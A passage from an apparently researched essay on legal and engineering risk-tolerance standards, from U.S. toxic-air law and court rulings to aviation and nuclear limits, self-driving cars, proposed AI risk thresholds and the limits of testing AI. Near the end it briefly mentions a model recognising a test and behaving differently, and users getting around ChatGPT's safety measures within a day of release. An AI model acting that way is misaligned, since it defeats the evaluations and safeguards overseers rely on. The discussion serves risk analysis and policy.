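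A simple example shows how much harm a short list can leave untouched. Suppose that 100 substances each cause ten deaths a year, or 1,000 in total. A zero-risk standard eliminates all the harm from any substance it covers, but the agency applies it to only seven, as the EPA did under section 112. It prevents

7 × 10 = 70 deaths a year.

A looser standard removes only 60% of the harm from each substance but covers all 100. It prevents

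100 × 10 × 0.6 = 600 deaths a year.

To prevent as many deaths as the looser standard, the agency would have to apply the strict standard to 60 substances. If it still applied the strict standard to only seven, the looser standard would prevent more deaths as long as it removed more than 7% of the harm from each substance.

The strict standard does better if a few substances cause most of the harm and the agency regulates those first. In the example, it would break even if the seven substances caused 60% of all the deaths, making each about 20 times as deadly as each of the others. Such a concentration of harm is plausible, since Mendeloff reports that asbestos accounted for almost 90% of the deaths that five workplace standards were expected to prevent. But an agency that lists substances in response to lawsuits and petitions may not reach the worst ones first.

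The strict standard would also do better if companies cut their emissions to avoid being listed. To close the gap in the example, they would have to cut the harm from the 93 unlisted substances by 57%, which seems a lot to expect when the agency rarely lists a substance.

Mendeloff admits that the evidence for his theory is much weaker than the logic, and one of his own examples counts against it, because the EPA issued few rules under a loose standard. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covered 55,000 existing chemicals and set only a "no unreasonable risk" standard, but in its first five years the EPA used it to set rules only for asbestos, PCBs and chlorofluorocarbons. The EPA was much more productive when Congress gave it a complete list and a schedule, as in the 1990 amendments and the 1996 review of pesticides. Both laws also allowed some risk to remain, so it is hard to say how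 much of the improvement came from the schedule and how much from the standard.

### Dwyer's critique of symbolic legislation

Mendeloff treats excessive strictness as a mistake that legislators might agree to correct. John Dwyer is less hopeful in *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990). As Mank summarises him, legislators gained politically by voting for an "ample margin of safety" and left the EPA and the courts to balance health against jobs. Dwyer called the resulting programme "more symbolic than functional", because Congress had ignored the practical and political obstacles to carrying it out. On this account, legislators had little reason to repair the section, because voting for it had already served their purpose.

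The history of section 112 fits this account only in part. Senators competed to look tough on pollution in 1970, but they fought mainly over cars. Graham says the difference between the House and Senate bills on hazardous pollutants was major but received no publicity, so few voters can have rewarded anyone for this section. The negotiators also removed the outright ban, which would have been the more impressive symbol.

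Congress did repair the section, although it took 20 years. Goldstein and Carruth partly credit a law that made companies publish how many pounds of each toxic chemical they released. Industry expected the figures to cause an outcry and put up relatively little resistance to the 1990 amendments. The old law probably had much less symbolic value once people could see how much pollution continued under it.

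### The case for absolute words

Giovinazzo thinks that Congress overstated the EPA's duties on purpose. In his account, earlier laws had encouraged the states to set their own clean air goals and had achieved little. Congress therefore used absolute language at what he calls the front end of the process, where the law requires the EPA to act. At the back end, where officials work out the details, courts gave the agency room to be practical.

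His main example is the U.S. Supreme Court case *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001). Trucking companies and other industries had challenged the EPA's 1997 decision to tighten its limits on ozone and fine particles. The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to set limits that protect health with "an adequate margin of safety". Neither pollutant has a clearly safe level, so the companies argued that an agency that ignored cost would have had to set the limits at zero. Since the EPA had stopped short of zero, they said, it must have been following some principle that Congress had never given it. They wanted the Court to let the EPA weigh costs against benefits.

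The Court unanimously refused. Justice Scalia wrote that the Act plainly bars the EPA from considering cost when it sets these limits, and that the instruction to protect health gives the agency enough guidance. He didn't explain how an agency that ignores cost can arrive at any number above zero. Justice Breyer tried to explain this in a separate opinion, arguing that "safe" does not mean free of risk and that its meaning depends on context, since people call football equipment safe at a level of risk they would not accept in drinking water.

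Giovinazzo finds this unconvincing, though he supports the result. People accept the risks of football because they get something in return, so he thinks "context" is another word for cost. He also cites the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Gary Marchant, who found that the EPA's own evidence indicated substantial numbers of deaths from fine particles even at the new limit. He concludes that the agency must have considered cost without saying so.

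On Giovinazzo's own account, the defence depends on officials doing something that the law forbids and that they can't admit. The Court noted that proof of this would be grounds for overturning the limits. The public also loses the chance to argue about how much risk the agency is accepting and why. In exchange, the country got tighter limits on two common pollutants, which survived a determined attack by industry.

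Other parts of environmental law may work in a similar way. Sinden (2005), in *In Defense of Absolutes*, argues that companies have concentrated interests and a lot of money at stake, while the people who benefit from environmental protection are scattered and poorly organised. Cost-benefit analysis worsens this imbalance, she says, because its results are so easy to manipulate. An absolute rule gives the weaker side something to bargain with. Under the Endangered Species Act, for example, environmental groups rarely need to stop a project completely, because a credible threat to stop it lets them influence how it goes ahead.

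Section 112 partly supports her view. The EPA issued its final limits for asbestos, beryllium and mercury only after the Environmental Defense Fund won a court order, and it proposed limits for arsenic and radioactive pollutants because courts told it to. But environmental groups could use this threat only after the EPA listed a pollutant. The absolute standard also gave officials a reason not to list pollutants, because it made listing so consequential.

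### Why the same approach worked better for common pollutants

The two parts of the Clean Air Act had similar wording about safety, but they differed in almost everything else.

| | Common pollutants | Hazardous pollutants, 1970 to 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| When the EPA must act | It must review each limit every five years | Only after it chooses to list a pollutant |
| What the limit applies to | The concentration in outdoor air | Emissions from each type of plant |
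| Where cost comes in | When officials decide how to meet the limit | Unclear until the 1987 ruling |
| Typical evidence of harm | Studies of people at outdoor levels | Studies of workers or animals at much higher levels |

The EPA's handling of lead suggests that the trigger for listing a pollutant was especially important. In the early 1970s, the agency preferred to control lead by limiting it in petrol rather than listing it as a common pollutant. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court held that the EPA had to list lead because the agency had already accepted that it met the Act's conditions. Officials were reluctant to list pollutants under both parts of the Act, but a court could not have ordered a listing as easily under section 112.

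However, absolute wording does not settle disputes about what triggers regulation. In 2003, the EPA avoided regulating carbon dioxide by declaring that the Clean Air Act did not cover it as a cause of climate change. Giovinazzo considered this the sort of excuse Congress had meant to rule out. An appeals court sided with the agency in 2005, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2007.

The stage at which cost is considered also matters. States decide which sources to control to meet a limit on ozone in the air, and they can choose cheaper measures first. If a city misses the limit, its factories don't automatically have to close. Under section 112, a limit of zero would have applied directly to each plant within two years. The EPA could therefore announce a strict goal for ozone, but not for benzene, without threatening an industry with closure.

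Officials also had stronger evidence of harm from common pollutants than from hazardous ones. Goldstein and Carruth point out that benzene was known to cause leukaemia only at workplace concentrations about a thousand times higher than the worst expected outdoors. The EPA had to estimate the danger to the public from workplace cases, and industry could attack the estimate. With ozone, researchers could study people breathing it at ordinary outdoor levels. Because of this difference in evidence, the EPA would probably have regulated hazardous pollutants more slowly than common ones even if section 112 had forced it to list them.

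American drinking water law separates the absolute goal from the enforceable limit even more clearly. Three days after the vinyl chloride ruling, the D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's decision to recommend a level of zero for five known or probable carcinogens in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987). Water companies did not have to reach zero, only to meet separate limits that the EPA set as close to it as was feasible, taking cost into account. This let officials admit that no amount of a carcinogen was known to be safe, without requiring them to shut off anyone's water.

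## How risk-tolerance standards work and where they fail

American drinking water law separates a goal of zero from an enforceable limit, but most safety laws just tell an agency to keep people safe. Someone eventually asks a court whether "safe" means free of all risk. In well-known cases from the United States, Germany and the European Union, judges ruled that it doesn't, which left regulators to decide how much risk to accept.

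### Three courts on the meaning of safety

In the 1970s, the American workplace safety agency, OSHA, presumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, so it set limits as low as industry could meet and still stay in business. Under this policy, it cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1 in 1978. It had invited comments on whether 1 part per million was the lowest feasible limit, but not on whether workers were in danger at 10 parts per million.

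The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Justice Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and that before lowering a limit, OSHA must find a significant risk at the existing one. He wrote that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. He left OSHA to choose a figure in between. Stevens also pointed out that Congress had moved away from a zero-risk standard. An early version of the bill would have protected workers from "any" impairment of health. Senator Dominick asked how anyone could meet that standard when mosquitoes might bite employees in Florida, and Congress changed "any" to "material".

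The justices did not say that the risk from benzene was too small to regulate. An industry witness had estimated at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a working life of 45 years, this would give each worker a risk of

45 × 2/(30,000 × 6) = 1 in 2,000,

which is not far from Stevens's example of a significant risk. But OSHA had rejected the estimate and offered none of its own. It later did the calculation, put the risk at 10 parts per million at nearly one in ten, and adopted the same limit of 1 in 1987. The Court's ruling therefore gave OSHA a better justification for the limit, at the cost of nine years' delay. The two estimates also differed almost 200-fold, although both concerned the same chemical at the same concentration.

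In the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the owner of a nearby farm challenged the permit for a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces plutonium as it runs. German law required the operator to take every necessary precaution in light of existing science and technology. The judges held that officials could license a reactor even if nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty, but the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and lower still the more serious the possible harm. They did not require parliament to set a numerical limit in the statute, because they thought a rigid rule would hold back improvements in safety. They also said that parliament might have to reconsider its decision if new dangers emerged. The reactor never operated, and the government abandoned it in 1991 after years of political opposition and rising costs.

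The third case shows that an authority can reject zero risk and still be very strict. In 1998, the Council of the European Union banned four antibiotics that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, the only maker of one of the drugs, sued. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the alarm. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, explains why the Court of First Instance upheld the ban anyway. The judges agreed that officials could not act on a purely hypothetical risk. Officials also could not demand zero risk, since nobody can prove that an additive will never do harm. But they did not have to wait for proof of harm, particularly because antibiotic resistance is almost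 impossible to reverse. The court also held that scientists should advise on the size of a risk and political bodies should decide whether society should accept it.

### How regulators choose a number

Koessler and colleagues find three main methods for setting risk-tolerance standards. Some regulators look at the risks people already accept, such as the risk of driving. A few weigh costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied figures from other industries or countries, which may be why so many use a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death per person. The maritime industry borrowed its ratio of benefits to deaths from aviation, using company revenue to measure the benefits.

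Aviation's best-known figure is a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for any failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. Engineers derived it from the accident record. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of these. If new designs were to do no worse, all their system failures together could cause at most one catastrophe per 10 million hours. The engineers assumed that an airliner could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways, and gave each an equal share:

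1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

Regulators admit that the 100 was arbitrary, but it is still useful because it gives the designer of each system a target that doesn't depend on anyone else's work. Less dangerous failures are allowed to happen more often, as the table shows.

| Worst likely effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: smaller safety margins, more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
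| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Nuclear regulators start with the risk to people who live near a plant. In 1983, the American regulator proposed that a person living within a mile of a plant should face a risk of dying in a reactor accident no greater than a thousandth of their risk from all other accidents. Americans then had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal allowed a plant to add about 1 in 2 million. Officials also compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. Koessler and colleagues note that the regulator uses these goals mainly to decide whether to require new safety features at every plant, not to judge individual plants.

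British regulators apply the ALARP duty mainly to risks between their upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public and their lower limit of 1 in a million. HSE has suggested that a cost is "grossly" disproportionate at about twice the benefit for low risks to the public and about ten times for high ones, so the duty gets stronger as the risk approaches the upper limit.

Take a chemical works with 200 neighbours, each of whom has a 1 in 20,000 chance a year of dying in an explosion. A blast wall would remove this risk for the 25 years that the works will stay open, preventing

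200 × 1/20,000 × 25 = 0.25 deaths.

If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the wall's benefit is £500,000. With a factor of ten, the owner has to build it unless it costs more than £5 million. If each neighbour's risk were only 1 in 500,000, the wall would prevent 0.01 deaths, a benefit of £20,000, and with a factor of two the owner would have to spend no more than £40,000. A 25-fold reduction in risk therefore reduces the most the owner must spend 125-fold.

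Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues complain that ALARP is vague, encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation. They are right that it is vague. In the first version of the example, a regulator who used a factor of three would let the owner refuse a £2 million wall, while one who used a factor of ten would require it. But ALARP also requires an operator to reconsider a precaution whenever it gets cheaper, whereas an operator who has met a fixed threshold has no further duty.

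### How likelihood and severity combine

The German judges' principle, that worse accidents must be less likely, leaves open how much less likely. HSE's criterion for large accidents allows a frequency of at most one in 5,000 a year for an event that kills 50 people, or an average of

50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01 deaths a year.

Suppose a regulator allows an accident that would kill 50 people to have a one in 5,000 chance of happening each year, which averages 0.01 deaths a year. A regulator who cared only about the average would allow an accident that would kill 5,000 people to have a one in 500,000 chance, since the average is the same. Many people think one disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents, because a disaster can destroy a whole community and overwhelm its hospitals. A regulator who agreed might require the larger accident to be 10,000 times less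 likely than the smaller one instead of 100 times, or one in 50 million a year.

Countries set very different limits on acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The Swiss limit is 100,000 times stricter. Some of the gap may reflect differences in what each limit covers, but the harm of a death is unlikely to differ enough between the two countries to justify the rest.

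The scope of a risk limit can matter as much as its number. American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. Officials replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the previous total of 90. If they had instead kept the limit of 30 in a million for each hazard but divided the hazards into ten types, they would have raised the total allowed risk from 90 to 300 in a million.

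For the worst feared harms from AI, these methods give very small tolerable probabilities. If we extend the British average of 0.01 deaths a year to an event that would kill all 8 billion people, the tolerable probability is about one in 800 billion a year. HSE never meant its criterion to be used this way. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 comes to about one in 20,000 a year, which is 40 million times the tolerable probability. Nobody could show that an AI system met a limit of one in 800 billion, so the limit would have the same effect as a zero-risk standard.

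### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the clearest case of AI for which legislators have openly accepted that some people will die. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car drives itself "safely" if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard". Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and Britain's roads safer overall.

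A careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If such people cause half of all road deaths while doing a small share of the driving, a car that only matched careful drivers would be nearly twice as safe as the average. But police don't record separate crash rates for careful drivers, so officials will have to estimate the benchmark. They will also have to decide whether to approve a car that crashes less often than a careful driver but sometimes makes a mistake no careful driver would make, such as failing to recognise a person in a costume. The Act's wording could support either decision.

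United Nations rules, which many countries apply to new cars, use a similar benchmark. Under Regulation 157, which governments adopted in 2020 for cars that steer themselves in a motorway lane, the system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To decide what is preventable when another car cuts in, the regulation includes a model of a competent and careful driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to notice the danger and another 0.75 to start braking. At 60 km/h, this driver travels about 19 metres before the car begins to slow. If another car cuts in so closely that the model driver would hit it, the regulation does not require the system to avoid it either. A 2022 amendment raised the top speed for such systems from 60 to 130 km/h. In January 2026, a UN working party approved draft rules for automated driving in general. Under the draft, a manufacturer has to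 present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that its system is free of "unreasonable" risk.

The European Union has gone further by including a number in its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles: an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 50 km/h, that is one death every 500 million kilometres.

The argument for accepting imperfect self-driving cars comes largely from *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They modelled American road deaths in hundreds of possible futures. In each, they compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over the long term, waiting never saved a significant number of lives, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional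 deaths.

Very little of that total comes from the safety of the first cars. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If cars that were 10% safer did a tenth of all the driving, they would save

40,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 400 lives a year,

or 4,000 over a decade. The much larger figures depend on the assumption that self-driving cars improve with experience on the road. If companies release them early, the cars become very safe sooner, and more people already own one when they do. Where companies can learn as quickly from simulations and from test cars with a human ready to take over, waiting costs far fewer lives. The argument also transfers poorly to AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. A car maker can learn from a fatal crash and fix the fault in every other car, but nobody could use the lessons of an accident that killed most of humanity.

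### The proposal for AI risk thresholds

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed that companies developing the most advanced AI models write down risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of the harm they would accept. Companies had no such stated limits at the time. Under the proposal, a company would first set its limit, then model the steps by which an AI system could lead to harm, and finally find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards. That level would become its capability threshold.

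The following example uses invented figures. A company decides that its model may add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. It estimates that 20 groups a year attempt such an attack, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI and a 1 in 10,000 chance with the model's help. The model would then add

20 × (1/10,000 − 1/100,000) = 1.8 in 1,000,

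which is too much. If filters kept half of the groups from getting any help, the added risk would fall to 0.9 in 1,000, and the company could release the model. The company can also work out the most help that an unfiltered model may give. If the model raised each group's chance of success to 6 in 100,000, it would add

20 × (6/100,000 − 1/100,000) = 1 in 1,000,

exactly the limit. The company could then test how much the model helps novices with laboratory tasks and require filters if it seemed to help that much.

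Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. A company can measure different dangers in the same unit, so it doesn't spend heavily on preventing cyberattacks while neglecting a greater risk from biological weapons. Managers who set the limit before they have an exciting new model find it harder to decide that its risk is acceptable after all. Regulators can also let companies find the cheapest safeguards. But because risk estimates for AI are so poor, Koessler and colleagues want the thresholds only to inform decisions about releasing models, not determine them.

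### What companies and the EU did instead

In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless they took adequate measures. The promise allowed them to define these thresholds by a model's abilities instead of by estimates of risk, and most of them did.

AI companies had practical reasons for adopting capability thresholds. A company can find out in a few weeks whether its model can guide a novice through a laboratory procedure, but it can't find out how many groups want to make a weapon, because intelligence agencies hold much of that information. A company that uses capability thresholds also doesn't have to write down how many deaths it would accept, a statement that could hurt it badly in front of an American jury.

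A company that sets a capability threshold accepts some risk. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out that companies can do this without stating how much risk they accept. Outsiders can't easily tell, and the company may not know either. It might require safeguards when a model raises the probability of a cyberattack by one in a million, but require them for an equally deadly biological attack only when the increase reaches one in 1,000. Koessler and colleagues add that a company that considers whether a capability could cause disaster, but not how likely that is, may set its threshold too low and hold back a useful model. Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, so that a company acts before a model reaches the dangerous level.

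The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines the two approaches. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that accept its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system. They must also define tiers for each risk, explain why the risk below a given tier is acceptable, allow a margin of safety, and not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. Companies must define the tiers by a model's abilities and may add estimates of risk. The code's drafters did not say how much risk is acceptable. A company could set its tolerance for a catastrophe at one in 100 or one in a million and still follow the required steps, though EU officials could challenge its reasons.

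*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and only Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored above 10%. No company gave both a severity and a probability for the harm it would tolerate. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what chance of this it would accept. xAI set its line for deliberate misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, also without a probability. Google DeepMind declined to set criteria for acceptable risk from models that pursue the wrong goals, because it considered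 its thresholds for them exploratory.

These scores measure what companies have written, not what they do. The graders work at SaferAI, which had helped one of the 12 companies, G42, write its policy, and they used a benchmark that one of them had co-written. But anyone can check their main finding by looking for a probability in the policies. The graders also calculated that a company adopting the best practice of any of the 12 on every criterion would score 75% for governance, such as audits and board oversight, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. AI companies could therefore improve their governance a good deal by copying one another, but none of them has yet worked out how to state and apply a risk tolerance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that safety practices for advanced AI often fit poorly with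 established risk management, and may even undermine it.

### Measuring risk against competitors' models

Several companies count only the risk that their model adds to what is already available, including their competitors' models. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a poison, keeping an equally capable model off the market protects very few people.

The trouble is that the baseline rises with each release. Imagine that every company may add up to 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, compared with the most dangerous model on the market. The first company releases a model that adds 0.9 in 1,000. The second compares its own model with the first, finds that it adds another 0.9, and releases it. After five releases, the total is

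5 × 0.9 = 4.5 in 1,000,

and every company has kept to its limit. Had they all compared their models with a world without AI, only the first could have gone ahead without better safeguards.

Koessler and colleagues describe a worse version, in which companies also count the models they expect competitors to release. Each company could then behave recklessly because it expected the others to, even if all would prefer to be careful. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a particular date and requiring everyone to use it. But a company with good safeguards might then have to hold back a model while a competitor outside the regulator's reach sold a more dangerous one. A fixed baseline therefore works best when it applies to every company that could build such a model.

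### False precision and convenient estimates

A precise risk figure can look like a measurement even when it is based on guesses. In the biological attack example, the company estimated that 20 groups would try and that the model would raise each one's chance of success by 9 in 100,000, so it would report an added risk of 1.8 in 1,000. If the number of groups and the increase per group could each be ten times too high or too low, the added risk could be anywhere from about 1 in 55,000 to roughly 1 in 6.

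Older industries have made large errors despite having much better data. American nuclear regulators have long used a target of at most one severely damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for a combined 14,500 years or so, and five cores had melted (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or one per 2,900 years. The comparison is a little unfair, since most of these reactors were older designs outside the United States. But three of the five cores melted after a single tsunami, and calculations that treat failures as independent miss such events. A software error could similarly affect every copy of an AI model at once.

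Estimates can also be wrong because the people making them want a particular answer. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The managers may have believed their figure, but they also needed a low one to justify the flight schedule. An AI company that will lose billions if its estimate exceeds a threshold has at least as strong a motive to underestimate the risk.

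Putting a failure in the wrong severity category can do as much damage as getting its probability wrong. Boeing classed the unwanted activation of a flight-control system on its 737 MAX as a "major" failure in normal flight, because it assumed pilots would correct it within seconds. Boeing therefore had to show only that the failure would happen less than once per 100,000 flight hours, instead of once per billion. The system activated wrongly on two flights less than five months apart, in 2018 and 2019. The crews lost control, and 346 people died.

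Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of an estimate to different assessors, so that no one could adjust an answer to reach a convenient total. One group might judge how easily a terrorist could obtain a virus, and another how easily the terrorist could release it. Regulators could also make their own estimates. Both measures would make manipulation harder, but they would help little if the assessors and regulators all lacked the same evidence, which tests on a model might not supply.

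### Who sets the limit and who bears the risk

Regulators chose the limit that Boeing had to meet, but AI companies mostly choose their own. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies had published a process for setting these limits, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside advice or public opinion on how much risk to tolerate.

Even a company that estimated its risks honestly would probably set the limit too high, because it can't lose more than it owns. Imagine a company worth $500 billion that would make $10 billion from releasing a model, and a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion and bankrupt the company. The release is profitable on average for the company as long as the chance of disaster is below

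10 billion / 500 billion = 2%.

If the company's profit were the only benefit, the release would be worthwhile for the world only below

10 billion / 10 trillion = 0.1%.

The model would also benefit its users, so the right limit is higher than 0.1%, but the company has no reason to work out how much higher. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, but still encourage companies to start experimenting with them, because companies that release models without thresholds are already deciding how much risk to accept.

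Official limits still have to deal with consent. HSE tolerates ten times as much risk for workers as for the public, 1 in 1,000 a year instead of 1 in 10,000, partly because workers are paid and have some choice about the job. A limit on each person's risk also prevents an operator from justifying a very high risk to one family by pointing to benefits for a million customers. Some American rules for oil and gas plants are stricter near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are less able to protect themselves.

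AI companies sell their models worldwide, and a virus that somebody made with a model's help would spread beyond the model's users. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot would bear some of the risk from a decision made in California, without a vote in American elections or a share in the profits. In the Kalkar case, the judges described the uncertainty that remains after every reasonable precaution as a burden all citizens must bear. That is a fair answer to a German farmer, who could vote for a party that opposed the reactor and who used electricity like everyone else, but a much weaker one to the farmer in Malawi. If companies needed the consent of everyone at risk, however, a single refusal would stop them, and the rule would amount to a ban. An international agreement on limits would be a compromise that gives the farmer's government a say without giving every person a veto.

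## What testing and proof can show about an AI system's safety

Once a regulator sets a limit on risk, a company needs evidence that its system meets that limit. Tests can show that a failure rate is below a moderate limit, but no number of tests can show that it is zero. A mathematical proof can rule out a failure completely, but only if the proof's description of the world is correct, and it may not be. Neither method can currently show that a general-purpose AI system carries no risk of serious harm.

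### How much a clean test record shows

Suppose that a system fails in a fraction p of all uses, and that testers run n independent trials. The chance that every trial succeeds is (1 − p)^n. If the testers see no failures, they can rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean record very unlikely. By convention, "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%, so the largest value they can't rule out satisfies

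(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 such trials, the bound is about 1 in 100. To bring it down to one in a million, testers need about 3 million trials without a failure. The bound never reaches zero, so a company could not show by testing that its system meets a zero-risk standard, even if the system were perfect.

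A system that only just meets the limit will usually fail such a test. If the true failure rate is one in 2 million, half the limit of one in a million, the system has only about a 22% chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure. Testers can allow one failure, but they then need about 4.7 million trials. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore chooses the number of trials to limit both the chance that a dangerous system passes and the chance that an acceptable one fails.

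The table applies the rule to four limits. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the target for the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) estimates that human drivers have about one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. The other two limits are the medical system's error rate from the earlier example and the aviation limit for catastrophic failures.

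| Limit | Clean trials needed | What that would take |
|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B: 1 failure in 10,000 emergencies | 30,000 | Simulated emergencies |
| Medical system: 1 serious harm in 10 million answers | 30 million | £150 million, if doctors check answers for £5 each |
| Self-driving car: 1 fatal accident in 250 million km | 750 million km | 20 years for 100 cars that each drive 1,000 km a day |
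| Aircraft: 1 catastrophic failure in 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours | 340 years for 1,000 simulators running non-stop |

Testing can show that a system meets the nuclear target but not the aviation one. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that measuring the reliability of such software by statistical testing was infeasible. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the scientifically justifiable levels of reliability "relatively modest".

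Airliners fly with such software anyway, because engineers also examine how people wrote it. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains that the aviation standard sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and that meeting them gives engineers confidence that a program has no faults at all. If q is the probability that it has none, and p is its failure rate if it does have some, the chance of n uses without failure is

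q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^n.

If engineers are 99% confident that a program has no faults, the chance that it runs without failing is at least 99%, however long it runs. Testing alone can't support such a claim. But the claim still leaves a 1% chance of a fault. Engineers also reach that confidence by reading requirements and code that people wrote to be understood, and nobody can yet inspect a large neural network that way.

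### Why test results mean less for AI

The rule of three assumes that testers choose trials at random from the conditions in which people will use the system. Suppose that questions about children make up 10% of the medical system's test but 40% of its real use. If it does serious harm in 10 per million answers about children and 1 per million others, the test will suggest a rate of

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 per million,

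while users will experience

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 per million.

A company that knows the real mix can correct for this by giving the answers about children more weight, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes, but it can't correct for a kind of question it never thought to include. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a partial solution, which is to keep testing until the estimated chance of meeting a new kind of failure drops below a limit. But the simplest form of this method also assumes that every test question comes from a single, unchanging mix.

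An AI system can change the conditions in which it is used. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely. That record would become a poor guide to its future safety if other drivers got used to such cars and began to drive more aggressively around them.

Some people also try to make AI systems fail. Suppose that one question in a billion leads the medical system to explain how to poison somebody. A test of three million random questions would have only a 0.3% chance of including that question, but a person who found it could use it every day and share it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safety measures within a day of release.

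Tests can also miss some of a model's abilities. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, note that prompting models to reason step by step revealed unexpected abilities. A test therefore gives a lower bound on a model's abilities, but a company needs an upper bound to show that its model is harmless. A model might also recognise a test and behave differently, in which case more trials of the same kind would add nothing.

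Finally, companies keep changing their models, and strictly speaking, clean trials of one version don't count toward the next. If the medical company updated its system every three months and repeated the full test each time, it would spend £600 million a year on checking answers.

### Whether AI lacks the theory that safety tests need

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that regulators can't obtain scientific assurance of an AI system's safety before release. In their view, regulators can rely on tests of other products because a causal theory connects the tests to later use. For example, a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will also protect them at 30, because Newton's laws imply a smaller force. Deep learning, the method behind modern AI, has no such theory. A network learns whatever patterns help it during training, and nobody can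 say in advance which ones it will use.

One example is a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. In a small set of test questions, the word "help" happens to appear in every dangerous request and in none of the safe ones. A toy that refused any request containing that word would get a perfect score, but it would still answer a dangerous request that didn't contain it.

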